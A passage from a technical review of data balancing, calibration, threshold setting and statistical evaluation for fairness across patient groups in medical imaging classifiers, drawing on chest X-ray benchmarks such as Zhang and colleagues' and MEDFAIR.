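Upsampling's results depended on careful tuning. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only models with weak regularisation and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for upsampling and by 1.5 for downsampling. They therefore recommend trying downsampling first.

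They also point out that upsampling resembles downsampling if training stops early. In the hospital with 900 patients in group A and 100 in group B, after 1,000 draws split equally between the groups, the network would have seen about 43% of group A's patients and over 99% of group B's. It would have seen each patient in group B five times on average, so it could begin memorising those patients while much of group A was still new to it.

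Reweighting avoids the copies but makes each training step noisier. An ordinary batch of 64 contains only about six patients from group B, each with a weight of 5. Late in training, when the average adjustment is near zero, this batch is about as noisy as an equal-share batch of 23. The figure of 23 follows from the effective sample size of 360 in the previous section.

Downsampling is harder to recommend when the disease is rare. Suppose that 36 of 900 patients in group A (4%) and 2 of 100 in group B (2%) have a collapsed lung. Cutting group A to 100 patients would leave about four of its 36 cases. Upsampling group B to 900 would keep all 36 but show the network the same two sick patients from group B many times. Neither method provides the additional sick patients that group B needs.

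*The Group Robustness is in the Details* qualifies the advice to downsample. It balanced only the classes, not the attributes, and trained on CelebA for about three times as long as usual. Upsampling and reweighting ended up no better than no balancing on CelebA and CivilComments, while downsampling helped on CelebA. Downsampling hurt on Waterbirds because it shrank the common class, including its 184 land birds photographed over water, by a factor of 3.3. The best method on Waterbirds and CivilComments was a mixture that discarded part of the larger class, to a ratio of 2:1 or 3:1, and then upsampled the smaller class until the two were equal.

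In the same experiments, larger models generally had better worst-group accuracy when pretraining was combined with a suitable form of balancing. The gain was as much as 12 points among models that fitted all their training data. Increasing model size therefore doesn't inevitably cause the harm that Sagawa and colleagues found.

Later work has not settled when balancing helps. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) review studies that found large gains from balancing and others where equal group sizes made no difference or were not the best choice.

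### Groups, or groups and diagnoses?

All the balanced sets in the table equalise combinations of answer and attribute. The balanced training in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark equalises only the groups. These operations do different things to the hospital's 1,000 patients:

| Training set | Group A, sick | Group A, healthy | Group B, sick | Group B, healthy | Share sick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
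| Original | 36 | 864 | 2 | 98 | 3.8% |
| Groups upsampled | 36 | 864 | 18 | 882 | 3.0% |
| Every combination upsampled | 864 | 864 | 864 | 864 | 50% |
| Link removed by reweighting | 34 | 866 | 4 | 96 | 3.8% |

Upsampling the groups does not remove the link between group and diagnosis, since patients in group A are still twice as likely to be sick. A network that can identify a patient's group can still use it to predict the diagnosis.

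Upsampling every combination removes that clue, because half of each group is now sick. In this hospital it would also show the network each of group B's two sick patients 432 times, so the network could easily memorise them.

The last row removes the link more gently. It follows the definition of joint balancing by Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, which gives a patient with diagnosis $y$ in group $g$ the weight

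$$\frac{P(y)\,P(g)}{P(y,g)}.$$

Sick patients in group B get a weight of 1.9, and everyone else gets a weight close to 1. Both groups then have a disease frequency of 3.8%, and the overall frequency doesn't change. A developer who also wants the groups to count equally can multiply these weights by the usual group weights.

Balancing only the diagnoses can make group imbalance worse, as Schrouff and colleagues prove. In this hospital, raising the share of sick patients to 50% without regard to group would lower group B's share of the training data from 10% to about 7.7%, because group B has fewer of the sick patients whose records the developer copies.

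Whether to remove the link depends on where it comes from. The network should not rely on the link if sick patients from group B are missing because of how the hospital collected its images, but the link is useful if group B really has a lower risk. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for a regression model, that relying on a correlated but non-causal feature can improve predictions for new cases from the same population. Removing the link can therefore make predictions less accurate where it still holds.

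### What happens to the risk estimates

Changing the disease frequency in training changes the model's scores. Suppose that 2% of patients have a disease and the developer resamples until 50% of the training set has it. Resampling multiplies everyone's odds of disease (the probability of having it divided by the probability of not having it) by 49, so a patient at 2% risk gets a score of 50% and a patient at 10% risk gets 84%. A hospital that flags scores above 10% would then flag everybody whose real risk is above 0.23%.

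If $s$ is the score, $\pi$ the real disease frequency and $\pi^*$ the frequency in training, Bayes' rule gives the corrected risk:

$$p=\frac{s\,\dfrac{\pi}{\pi^*}}{s\,\dfrac{\pi}{\pi^*}+(1-s)\,\dfrac{1-\pi}{1-\pi^*}}.$$

A score of 50% becomes 2% again, and a score of 90% becomes about 16%. The correction leaves AUROC unchanged.

When every combination of group and diagnosis has been upsampled, a single correction for all patients is no longer enough if the network can infer the group. Using the overall frequency of 3.8% would give an average patient in group B a risk of 3.8% instead of 2%. The correction must use each group's own frequency, so the hospital must know every new patient's group, which balanced training does not otherwise require. *Correcting Classifiers for Sample Selection Bias in Two-Phase Case-Control Studies* compares corrections for a similar design, in which a classifier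 learns from four strata of equal size and predicts for a population where their sizes differ.

*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) found in simulations with logistic regression that balancing the outcomes led to strongly overestimated risks without improving the ranking of patients. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) balanced the outcomes equally in ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients, using upsampling, downsampling, and SMOTE, which creates artificial patients by interpolating between real ones. The median change in AUROC was between −0.002 and −0.01. The Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, rose by 0.029 to 0.080, which means the predictions got worse.

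The individual results suggest that the formula isn't always safe to apply directly. In data on deaths in intensive care, 4.6% of records were positive, so equal balancing should shift the log-odds by about 3.0. Downsampling produced a calibration intercept of −3.16, close to that prediction (a negative intercept means the model overestimates risk). Upsampling produced only −0.91, so subtracting the full 3.0 would have turned an overestimate into a large underestimate. This is probably because the flexible model fitted the copied patients closely, after which the copies had little further effect, as in Byrd and Lipton's networks. But in a model for undiagnosed diabetes, upsampling produced about the full shift, with an intercept of −3.27 against a predicted shift of 3.2.

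Recalibrating on held-out patients with the real disease frequency is therefore safer, although Andersen and colleagues cite simulations in which recalibration did not fully repair the damage. They recommend training on the original data and lowering the threshold if the aim is to catch more cases. However, their evidence concerns overall performance, and they did not test whether balancing combinations of group and diagnosis helps the worst-served group.

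### When the shortcut survives balancing

Joint balancing makes group and diagnosis independent in the training data, but the model's predictions can still depend on the group. Schrouff and colleagues used causal graphs (diagrams of which variables influence which) to work out when this happens.

Balancing works best when the disease causes the signs in the image, the group affects separate parts of the image, and nothing else links the two. Schrouff and colleagues simulated these conditions with pictures of handwritten digits. The task was to tell low digits from high ones, and a strip of coloured noise usually matched the answer. On test pictures without that link, joint balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 38% to 84%.

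A model can keep using a shortcut after balancing if a third factor is also related to the answer. When Schrouff and colleagues added a green cross whose position was related to the answer, and balanced only the colour, worst-group accuracy was 56%. A hospital could have the same problem if it balanced race and diagnosis while one type of scanner remained more common among sick patients.

Balancing also fails when disease and group affect the same feature. Suppose a shadow appears on the X-ray of everyone who is sick and everyone in group B. If all four combinations of group and diagnosis are equally common, two-thirds of patients with the shadow are sick, so a model that relies only on the shadow will flag them all, including every healthy patient in group B. In the digit version of this problem, accuracy was 67% overall and 0% in the worst group.

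Balancing creates a different problem when the inputs cause the outcome, as when a model predicts heart attacks from blood pressure and smoking. Making heart attacks equally common in a low-risk group requires oversampling its patients who had one. These patients tend to have higher blood pressure, so balancing changes how a genuine risk factor is related to the group. Schrouff and colleagues tested such a task, predicting from a review's text whether readers would find it helpful. Compared with balancing only the outcomes, joint balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 9% to 40% on test data where the shortcut was not linked to the outcome, but accuracy on data like each model's own training set was 57% instead of 66%. Adding a penalty to make predictions independent of the shortcut worked better on the original data than on the balanced data, so combining the two remedies can be worse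 than using the penalty alone.

The causal graph behind real images is rarely known. On CelebA, joint balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 31% to 67%, still well below the overall accuracy of 84%. Pretraining raised worst-group accuracy to 73% but did not close the gap. After further tests, Schrouff and colleagues suspected that another attribute, which they had not balanced, was also related to hair colour.

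## How do we know which group is worst served, and can training change that?

Which group appears worst served can depend on the measure of error and, in a small test set, on chance alone. Training can help if the model ranks a group's patients poorly because it has learned too little about them. But changing how much each group counts in training is a poor way to fix gaps that come from the decision threshold, wrong labels or images that are hard for anyone to classify.

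### Different measures, different worst groups

A group's average loss partly reflects how common the condition is in that group. In MIMIC-CXR, the frequency of collapsed lung is 4.0% for White patients and 1.8% for Black patients. A model that gave every patient the average risk in their group would have a cross-entropy of about 0.17 for White patients and 0.09 for Black patients. White patients would look almost twice as badly served, although the AUROC would be 0.5 in both groups. Because group DRO chooses its weights by loss, it may favour the group in which the disease is more common.

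Accuracy has a similar problem. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) presents a statistical toolbox for comparing groups and applies it to a network that recognises malignant skin lesions. Accuracy differed significantly between patient groups, but the differences mostly followed how common malignancy was in each group. None of the differences in AUROC were significant.

The usual measure of calibration error overstates the error more for small groups than for large ones. It sorts patients into bins by predicted risk and averages the absolute difference between the predicted and observed frequencies. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated and everyone in a bin has a 30% risk. With 90 patients in the bin, the observed frequency will differ from 30% by about 4 percentage points on average, and with 10 patients by about 11. A group of 100 patients would therefore look much worse calibrated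 than a group of 900, even if the model's estimates were equally good for both. Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox includes a version of the measure that corrects for this.

Error rates can even rank the same two groups in opposite orders. In their chest X-ray benchmark, Zhang and colleagues trained models to predict "No Finding", the label for an X-ray without any abnormality. At the same threshold, the pooled model labelled a larger share of abnormal X-rays as normal for Black patients than for White patients, but it also recognised a larger share of Black patients' normal X-rays. The two groups did not differ significantly in AUROC or calibration error. Whether Black patients were worse served depends on how much worse it is to miss a disease than to raise a false alarm.

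Even the best possible model generally performs differently across groups when the groups differ in their mix of cases, as *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows. Suppose the best model misclassifies 5% of clear X-rays and 50% of ambiguous ones. If 10% of group A's X-rays and 40% of group B's are ambiguous, the lowest achievable error rates are 9.5% for group A and 23% for group B. No training method could lower group B's error rate below 23% without better inputs, such as a second type of scan. The paper suggests reweighting the test patients so that the groups have a similar mix of cases before comparing them.

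### Is the gap in the ranking or at the threshold?

A model can serve a group badly because it separates the group's sick and healthy patients poorly, which lowers the group's AUROC, or because the threshold shared by all groups suits this one poorly. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested which problem is more common. They used 702,206 chest X-rays, skin images and retinal images from ten public datasets. They processed the images with 13 public encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of several hundred numbers, and fitted a logistic regression to these numbers for each condition and encoder. This gave 133 models, of which 117 were for chest X-rays (nine encoders times 13 findings).

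All the classifiers used pooled training. Each had one threshold for all patients, set to flag 80% of the positive images in the validation set. Lotfinia and colleagues defined a gap as the highest group value minus the lowest. To estimate how large a gap chance would produce, they resampled the test patients 1,000 times, keeping each patient's images together.

Among the chest X-ray datasets, only MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert recorded race. When Lotfinia and colleagues combined all the hospitals, the race gap in AUROC was significant in 40 of the 117 models. But all the Hispanic or Latino test patients came from MIMIC-CXR and most of the Asian patients from CheXpert, so a difference between hospitals could look like a difference between races. Within each hospital, no race gap in AUROC was significant, but many gaps in the false positive rate were.

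| Race gap within one hospital | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant AUROC gap | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Median AUROC gap | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| Median AUROC gap expected by chance | 0.046 | 0.033 |
| Median AUROC gap needed for significance, before correction for multiple tests | 0.082 | 0.065 |
| Models with a significant gap in false positive rate | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
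| Median gap in false positive rate | 0.118 | 0.059 |
| Median gap in false positive rate expected by chance | 0.038 | 0.029 |

At MIMIC-CXR's hospital, the median model produced 12 more false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding for the race group with the highest rate than for the group with the lowest. At CheXpert's hospital, the difference was 6 per 100.

The test for AUROC gaps would often have missed a true gap of 0.05, so the results do not show that the models ranked patients of every race equally well. In a check of the method, Lotfinia and colleagues assigned race at random and then added noise to the scores of the smallest group. This produced a median AUROC gap of 0.078, which the test detected only 64% of the time.

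Groups with fewer false alarms were not necessarily better served. In MIMIC-CXR, the race group with the lowest false positive rate also had the lowest sensitivity (true positive rate) in 60 of the 117 models, compared with about 29 expected by chance. Among patients under 40, the models raised a median of 13 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding for Hispanic or Latino patients and 28 for White patients. But they detected only 50 of 100 findings in Hispanic or Latino patients, compared with 70 in White patients. However, race gaps in sensitivity were not significant at either hospital, possibly because far fewer X-rays show a given finding than lack it.

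Age produced clearer differences in ranking. Within hospitals, the age gap in AUROC was significant in 64 of the 117 models. Gaps by type of insurance were significant in 59 models, but none remained significant when Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients in the same age band. AUROC gaps by sex within a hospital were significant only in PadChest, a Spanish dataset, where they appeared in 8 of 54 models, seven of which detected an enlarged heart. No AUROC gap was significant in the skin or retinal images, but many of the groups there were small. Gaps by skin type, race or ethnicity had to reach about 0.07 to 0.10 to count as significant.

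### Did race-balanced data close the gap?

Lotfinia and colleagues also trained 22 encoders of their own, some on a race-balanced set with 5,576 X-rays from each of five categories. Within hospitals, the race gap in false positive rate was significant in 75 of the 78 models that used the race-balanced encoders, with a median of 0.096. With encoders trained on the natural mix of patients, it was significant in 146 of 156 models, with a median of 0.089. In matched comparisons over all test patients, balancing changed the gap significantly in 15 of 78 pairs, widening it in seven and narrowing it in eight. An untrained encoder with random parameters gave about the same median gap, 0.093.

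The gap therefore doesn't seem to come from what the encoder learned. But this was only a partial test of balanced training, because only the encoders were trained on balanced data; the classifiers on top of them were still trained on pooled images. Downsampling to balance the data also cut the encoders' training set from 180,300 X-rays to 27,880.

### Why can moving the threshold close a gap?

Suppose that a model's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 among the healthy and among the sick. In group A, healthy patients average 0 and sick patients 1.5. In group B, both averages are 0.4 lower. The distance between sick and healthy is the same, so the AUROC is 0.86 in both groups. A shared threshold still produces different error rates:

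| Group | Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 77% | 23% |
| B | 0.75 | 64% | 13% |
| B | 0.35 | 77% | 23% |

Lowering group B's threshold by 0.4 gives it the same error rates as group A without retraining. Retraining might also shift the scores, but less predictably. If group B instead had a lower AUROC because the scores of its sick and healthy patients overlapped more, no threshold could give it both of group A's error rates. The hospital would then need a better model or better data for group B.

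One likely reason for shifted scores is that a disease is more common in one group than another. Kina and Petersen point out in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) that ordinary training tends to calibrate a model to the disease frequency in each group it can recognise. Given the frequencies of collapsed lung in MIMIC-CXR, if a model that could infer race estimated a White patient's risk at 10%, it would estimate about 4.6% for a Black patient whose X-ray looked equally suspicious. Lotfinia and colleagues did not establish whether this explains the gaps they found.

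Kina and Petersen tested the idea on chest drains, the tubes that doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. In their training data from CheXpert, a drain appeared in 75% of the images with a collapsed lung and 25% of those without. The resulting network had an AUROC of 0.23, far worse than guessing, when it compared collapsed lungs without a drain to drained chests without a collapsed lung. Kina and Petersen then recalibrated the scores separately for images with and without drains, as if collapsed lungs were equally common in both groups. This raised the AUROC to 0.73 without changing the network.

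But the correction also lowered the AUROC from 0.995 to 0.73 on images where relying on the drain had given the right answer. The test set contained only 100 images, and a drain is a treatment rather than a protected group, so the size of the effect may not carry over to protected groups. Recalibrating groups separately changes how the model ranks patients across groups, but it cannot improve the AUROC within a group if it keeps that group's patients in the same order.

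### What do group-specific thresholds cost?

Thresholds that equalise error rates can lead to worse decisions. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, measure the quality of decisions by net benefit:

$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{\text{true positives}}{n}-\frac{t}{1-t}\cdot\frac{\text{false positives}}{n}.$$

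Here $n$ is the number of patients and $t$ is the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile. At $t=10\%$, finding one sick patient is worth nine false alarms. If the model is calibrated in every group and errors have the same consequences for everybody, a shared threshold of 10% gives each group its highest net benefit.

Suppose the hospital lowers group B's threshold to 4.6% to match group A's error rates. Among 100 patients in group B with a 5% risk, it will find five who are sick and raise false alarms for 95 who are not. Finding those five is worth only 45 false alarms, so the group is worse off. Raising group A's threshold instead would harm group A. Among 100 patients in group A with a 15% risk, the hospital would miss 15 who are sick, worth 135 false alarms, to avoid 85.

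If the scores are wrong for one group, a shared score threshold no longer corresponds to the same real risk in every group. If patients in group B with a score of 10% really have a 20% risk, the hospital should use a lower score threshold for group B to restore the shared threshold on real risk. Recalibrating the model for group B would have the same effect. *Designing equitable algorithms* gives an example from diabetes screening. With a model that leaves out race and ethnicity, a shared threshold would deny screening to nearly 14% of Asian patients although they could expect to benefit. It would also screen about 9% of White patients although they could expect more harm than benefit.

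A hospital should therefore check calibration within each group before it changes any thresholds, because different error rates alone do not show whether a second threshold would correct a mistake or introduce one. But checking calibration requires trustworthy outcomes. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues' argument assumes that the recorded outcomes are equally accurate in every group and that the hospital can treat everybody above the threshold.

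When places are limited, the hospital has to raise the threshold for at least one group. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) describes the resulting trade-off. Choosing thresholds for the greatest total benefit may leave one group with little benefit, while keeping that group's threshold closer to its ideal helps the group but reduces the total.

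Small groups also make thresholds hard to set. If a hospital uses 20 sick patients from group B to pick a threshold meant to catch 80% of such patients, the true share caught could easily be 10 percentage points higher or lower.

### What if the labels are wrong?

Most labels in MIMIC-CXR come from a program that reads radiologists' reports. To check it, Zhang and colleagues took 1,200 reports that the program had labelled "No Finding", about 200 from each combination of sex and ethnicity. A radiologist read the text, without the images, and confirmed 64.1% of the labels. Accuracy differed by age, and was highest for patients aged 18 to 40 and lowest for those over 80. It did not differ significantly by sex, ethnicity or combinations of the two.

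Errors on this scale distort any model's measured performance. A flawless model would call only about 64% of these X-rays normal and would be marked wrong on the other 36%. The models' AUROC was also much lower for older patients, so part of the age gap may come from the labels. But older patients often have several conditions, which makes their X-rays harder for the model and their reports harder for the program and the radiologist. The audit can't separate these explanations. It also covered only reports labelled "No Finding", so it did not measure how often the program wrongly reported an abnormality.

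Resampling cannot repair such errors because it copies or reweights wrong labels along with right ones. Suppose 20 of the 100 patients in group B are sick, but six of them are labelled healthy. After ninefold upsampling, the training set has 180 entries for sick patients, 54 of them mislabelled. The share is still 30%, but group B's wrong labels now influence the shared model more than they did under pooled training. A separate model for group B would learn from these labels alone. Pooling can help if other groups have more accurate labels, as it did with Subramonian and colleagues' coloured digits, but only if the network treats the groups as alike.

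Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, tested this by adding errors to the labels of mammograms. Their networks classified breast tissue as dense or not dense. The images were grouped by the manufacturer of the imaging machine, which a network could identify perfectly. In one group at a time, they relabelled 30% of the patients in the second-densest of four categories as not dense. They set a shared threshold on the validation set, using either correct labels or labels with the same errors, and always measured the results against the correct labels.

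| Group with wrong labels | Share of images | True positive rate, all labels correct | Wrong training labels, correct validation labels | Wrong training and validation labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.728 |
| Hologic | 89.0% | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.518 |

Correcting the validation labels repaired most of the damage in the large group. It helped the small group little, because the other groups largely determined the shared threshold. When Stanley and colleagues instead added the label errors to one of three random groups that the network could not tell apart, and set the threshold with correct labels, the true positive rate hardly changed in any group.

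A hospital that can check only some of its labels should probably start with the validation and test sets. Without correct labels in those sets, it can't set a sensible threshold or tell which group is worst served. Even careful reading of radiologists' reports would leave some errors, because the radiologists may have misjudged some images.

### How chance picks a worst group

Suppose a model serves five groups equally well and each group's measured AUROC has a standard error of 0.02. On average, the lowest of the five scores will be 0.023 below the true value and the highest will be 0.023 above it, so the expected gap between them is 0.047 even though the true gap is zero. With 24 groups, such as the combinations of sex, age band and ethnicity in Zhang and colleagues' data, the expected gap would be 0.078 if the standard error stayed the same. In practice it would be larger, because the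 groups would be smaller and their standard errors higher.

By a common approximation, even a standard error of 0.02 for an AUROC of 0.8 requires about 180 sick patients and many more healthy ones. If 2% of group B has a collapsed lung, a test set with 1,000 patients from the group contains only 20 sick patients, and the standard error is about 0.06.

Small groups are especially likely to rank worst by chance. If four groups have a standard error of 0.01 and a fifth, smaller group has one of 0.05, the fifth will look worst about 42% of the time, and best just as often, even when the model serves all five equally well. A developer who gives more weight to whichever group looks worst after each result may be reacting to noise.

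Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that common measures of the differences between groups are too high on average, and they proposed a correction. If $Y_k$ is the measured performance in group $k$, $\mu_k$ the true performance, $\sigma_k$ the standard error and $K$ the number of groups, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(Y)]=\operatorname{Var}(\mu)+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2.$$

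The variance between the measured scores includes the real variance between the groups and the average sampling variance. The correction subtracts an estimate of the sampling variance and sets negative results to zero. Suppose five groups have AUROCs of 0.78, 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.84, each with a standard error of 0.02. The variance of these scores is 0.0005 and the sampling variance is 0.0004, which leaves 0.0001. The real standard deviation between the groups is then about 0.01, less than half of the 0.022 calculated from the raw scores.

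Confidence intervals need a second correction. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test patients, adds sampling noise to the noise already in the data. Lum and colleagues simulated 5,000 people in 100 equal-sized groups with real differences in performance. Intervals meant to contain the true variance 95% of the time did so in 15% of simulations without a correction, 68% with one correction and 95% with both. On census data, the uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in true positive rate by race and by age, but the doubly corrected intervals were also consistent with no differences. The method estimates how much performance varies between groups but does not identify the worst-served group.

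Standard errors are also too small if researchers treat several images of one patient as independent. When Lotfinia and colleagues assigned race to patients at random, a test that treated each image as independent found a statistically significant gap in false positive rate 52% of the time. Resampling whole patients reduced this to 5%. Zhang and colleagues had almost six images per patient in MIMIC-CXR and appear to have resampled images rather than patients, so some of their confidence intervals may be too narrow.

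### How many patients does it take to show equal performance?

If a test finds no significant gap, the groups may be equally well served, or the test may have had too few patients to detect one. To show that performance is similar, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose the largest difference they would accept and conclude that the groups are equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for the difference, usually at the 90% level, lies within that margin.

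Watson, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments*, calculated how many patients an equivalence test needs. They counted two groups as equivalent if the ratio of their results was between 0.80 and 1.25. In their basic case, a quarter of the patients have the condition, and the model has a sensitivity and specificity of 75% in both groups. For an 80% chance of confirming equal sensitivity, the test needs about 900 patients if the groups are the same size and 2,600 if one group makes up 10% of the total. If the smaller group makes up 25%, the test needs about 1,200 patients, or 30,700 if only 1% of patients have the condition.

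Those margins allow large differences between groups. If a model detects 95 of 100 cancers in one group and 76 of 100 in another, the ratio is exactly 0.80, and Watson and colleagues think such a difference would probably be unacceptable. Requiring at least 90 detected cancers in the second group would raise the minimum ratio to about 0.95, but confirming that a model meets it would take many more patients.

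The choice of measure also affects whether a sample is large enough to confirm equal performance. Watson and colleagues give the example of a model for the return of colorectal cancer, with 1,981 non-White and 2,249 White patients. That sample was large enough to confirm equal sensitivity but gave almost no chance of confirming equal miss rates, although both measures describe the same errors. The range that counts as equal is only 5.8% to 9.1% for a miss rate of 7.3%, but 74% to 100% for the corresponding sensitivity of 92.7%. They also note that it isn't clear what margin would be clinically meaningful for AUROC.

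Some groups are too small for any statistical test to show whether the model treats them differently. If a model flags half of all patients but none of the four in a small group, chance alone would produce this result one time in 16, so even the most extreme outcome misses the usual 5% significance level. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this limit for different group sizes and overall rates. In simulations for *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a test confirmed a planted gap of 0.15 in about 9% of runs when the group had five members and in about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends treating groups below the limit as unresolved, and collecting more data or examining how the model reaches its decisions.

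### Tuning every recipe by the same rule

A comparison of recipes can mislead if researchers tune them differently. Zhang and colleagues used worst-group AUROC on the validation set both to select every model and to decide when to stop training, so differences in their results come from the training recipes. But this rule also gave their pooled model some protection for the worst-served group, which a developer who selects by overall performance would not get. In their earlier comparison on hospital records, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues gave each recipe its own selection rule, so their results combine the effects of training and selection.

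The selection rule can also hide what a method does. Zhang and colleagues tested several methods that penalise differences in error rates between groups. Selection by worst-group AUROC favoured weak penalties, so the chosen models did little to close those differences. Because the rule rejected the versions that did equalise error rates, a reader might wrongly conclude that the methods cannot do so.

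A method tried with more settings has more chances of getting a high validation score by luck. Zhang and colleagues tried 13 strengths for some of the penalties but only three settings for group DRO. If 13 versions of a model were equally good and their validation scores had independent standard errors of 0.02, the best score would on average be 0.033 too high. The real excess is smaller because all versions are scored on the same validation patients, but it is still a reason to make the final comparison on separate test patients, as Zhang and colleagues did.

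Kina and Petersen gave each mitigation method 50 tuning trials and repeated every experiment ten times. They selected models by the harmonic mean of the group scores, which falls between the ordinary average and the worst score. Their original network had group AUROCs of 0.995 and 0.226, which give an ordinary average of 0.61 and a harmonic mean of 0.37. A very low score pulls the harmonic mean down sharply, but the measure still uses data from every group, so it should be less sensitive than the worst score to noise in the smallest group.

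## Which recipe works best on medical images?

None of the three recipes is consistently best on medical images. On large chest X-ray collections, pooled and balanced training usually give the worst-served group nearly the same AUROC, and more elaborate fairness methods rarely do much better than either. Researchers have tested stratified training less often, and it never significantly beat balanced training in the one benchmark described here that included it.

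### The chest X-ray benchmark

Zhang and colleagues compared all three recipes on 376,206 images from MIMIC-CXR and 222,792 from CheXpert. They trained separate classifiers for three labels: "No Finding", collapsed lung and fracture. They grouped patients by race and ethnicity (White, Black or other), by sex, and by age in four bands. This gave 18 combinations of dataset, label and grouping.

The classifier was DenseNet-121, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Zhang and colleagues set aside a sixth of the images for testing and divided the rest into five parts. For each setting, they trained five networks, each on four of the parts, and used the remaining part to decide when to stop. They kept the setting with the highest average worst-group AUROC. To compare the chosen models, they resampled the test images and the five networks 250 times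 and calculated a 95% interval for the difference between each method and balanced training.

No method significantly beat balanced training on any measure, including AUROC, cross-entropy and calibration error. Balanced training sometimes beat pooled or stratified training, mostly in AUROC, and otherwise the three recipes were statistically indistinguishable. The paper plots the differences but doesn't give figures for them. It presents "No Finding" in MIMIC-CXR as representative of the other tasks.

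The occasional wins for balanced training are weak evidence. With so many combinations and several measures for each, a few intervals would exclude zero by chance. The intervals may also be too narrow, for the reason given in the previous section.

The ties are also weak evidence, at least for rare conditions. Black patients account for 5.4% of CheXpert, and 2.4% of their X-rays are labelled as showing a fracture, so the test set should contain only about 50 such images. With 50 positive images, an AUROC of 0.8 has a standard error of nearly 0.04. Comparing two models on the same images is more precise, because many of the same images are hard for both, but it could still miss a real difference of 0.01.

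### What the rival methods do

Three of the rivals tried to help whichever patients the model served worst. Group DRO keeps a weight $q_g$ for every group and updates it after each batch:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta L_h}}.$$

Suppose the loss is 0.6 in group B and 0.2 in group A, and the step size $\eta$ is 0.1. Group B's weight relative to group A's then grows by about 4% per batch. If these losses stayed constant, the relative weight would be more than seven times as large after 50 batches, but group B's loss should fall as its weight grows, which slows the increase. Group DRO did not significantly improve worst-group performance over balanced training.

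Just Train Twice and adversarially reweighted learning both train without group labels. Just Train Twice trains an ordinary pooled model, finds the training images it gets wrong, and trains a second model that gives those images more weight. Zhang and colleagues tried weights from 2 to 50. Adversarially reweighted learning trains a second network to put weight on the images where the classifier's loss is high.

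Both of these methods tended to produce worse and more poorly calibrated models than balanced training. Wrong labels, which the radiologist's audit found to be common, may be part of the reason. If an abnormal X-ray is labeled "No Finding" and the first model correctly calls it abnormal, Just Train Twice counts this as a mistake and gives the X-ray, with its wrong label, up to 50 times as much weight when training the second model.

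The other four rivals aimed at equalised odds:

- **Adversarial training** adds a second network that tries to guess a patient's group from the risk score and the true label. The classifier learns to make this guess fail.
- **MMDMatch** penalises differences between the groups' whole distributions of scores, separately for patients with and without the condition.
- **MeanMatch** penalises only differences between the average scores.
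- **FairALM** treats equal error rates as a constraint and adjusts the penalty for violating it during training.

All four drew equal numbers from each group in every batch, so they were balanced training with something added.

### How equalising error rates led to levelling down

For the two matching methods, the objective is in outline

$$\min_f\;\frac{1}{G}\sum_g L_g(f)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{g}\sum_{y}D\big(P(S\mid Y{=}y,\,G{=}g),\;P(S\mid Y{=}y)\big).$$

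Here $S$ is the risk score, $Y$ the label, $G$ the group, and $D$ a measure of distance between two distributions. With $\lambda=0$, only the balanced loss remains. Zhang and colleagues raised $\lambda$ in steps up to 100 and measured the effect on the networks' "No Finding" predictions for each ethnic group in MIMIC-CXR. They did the same for adversarial training.

At high penalty strengths, all three methods achieved equalised odds, and the differences between ethnic groups in true positive rate, false positive rate and average score fell to zero. But AUROC also fell sharply, and cross-entropy and calibration error rose. No group did better overall at any penalty strength. Where a group's true positive rate rose, its false positive rate rose too.

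This is severe levelling down, because even the worst-served group lost. An example shows why it happens so easily. Suppose the average score among sick patients is 0.7 in group A and 0.6 in group B, and among healthy patients 0.2 in group A and 0.3 in group B. The model could close both gaps by separating group B's sick and healthy patients better, but balanced training already encouraged that. Pulling group A's averages to 0.6 and 0.3 is much easier because it requires learning nothing new about the disease. If the penalty is strong enough, the easiest solution is to give every patient the same score, which reduces the penalty to zero and the AUROC to 0.5.

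The penalty also can't lower the balanced loss on the training data, because balanced training already minimises that loss. Any benefit to a group would have to come from better performance on new patients, which other kinds of regularisation sometimes improve. Zhang and colleagues found no such benefit.

In *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) argue that levelling down in diagnosis violates the medical principles of doing good and avoiding harm. They give more weight to gaps when patients compete for intensive care beds, but even then a less accurate model wastes some beds.

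### Ten datasets and eleven methods

Zong and colleagues built the MEDFAIR benchmark to test whether such results hold beyond chest X-rays. Its ten datasets include skin and retinal photographs and CT and MRI scans, and range in size from 370,955 X-rays to fewer than 200 brain scans. The eleven methods it compares include pooled training, balanced training by upsampling, and a separate final classifier for each group on shared features, but not a fully separate model for each group.

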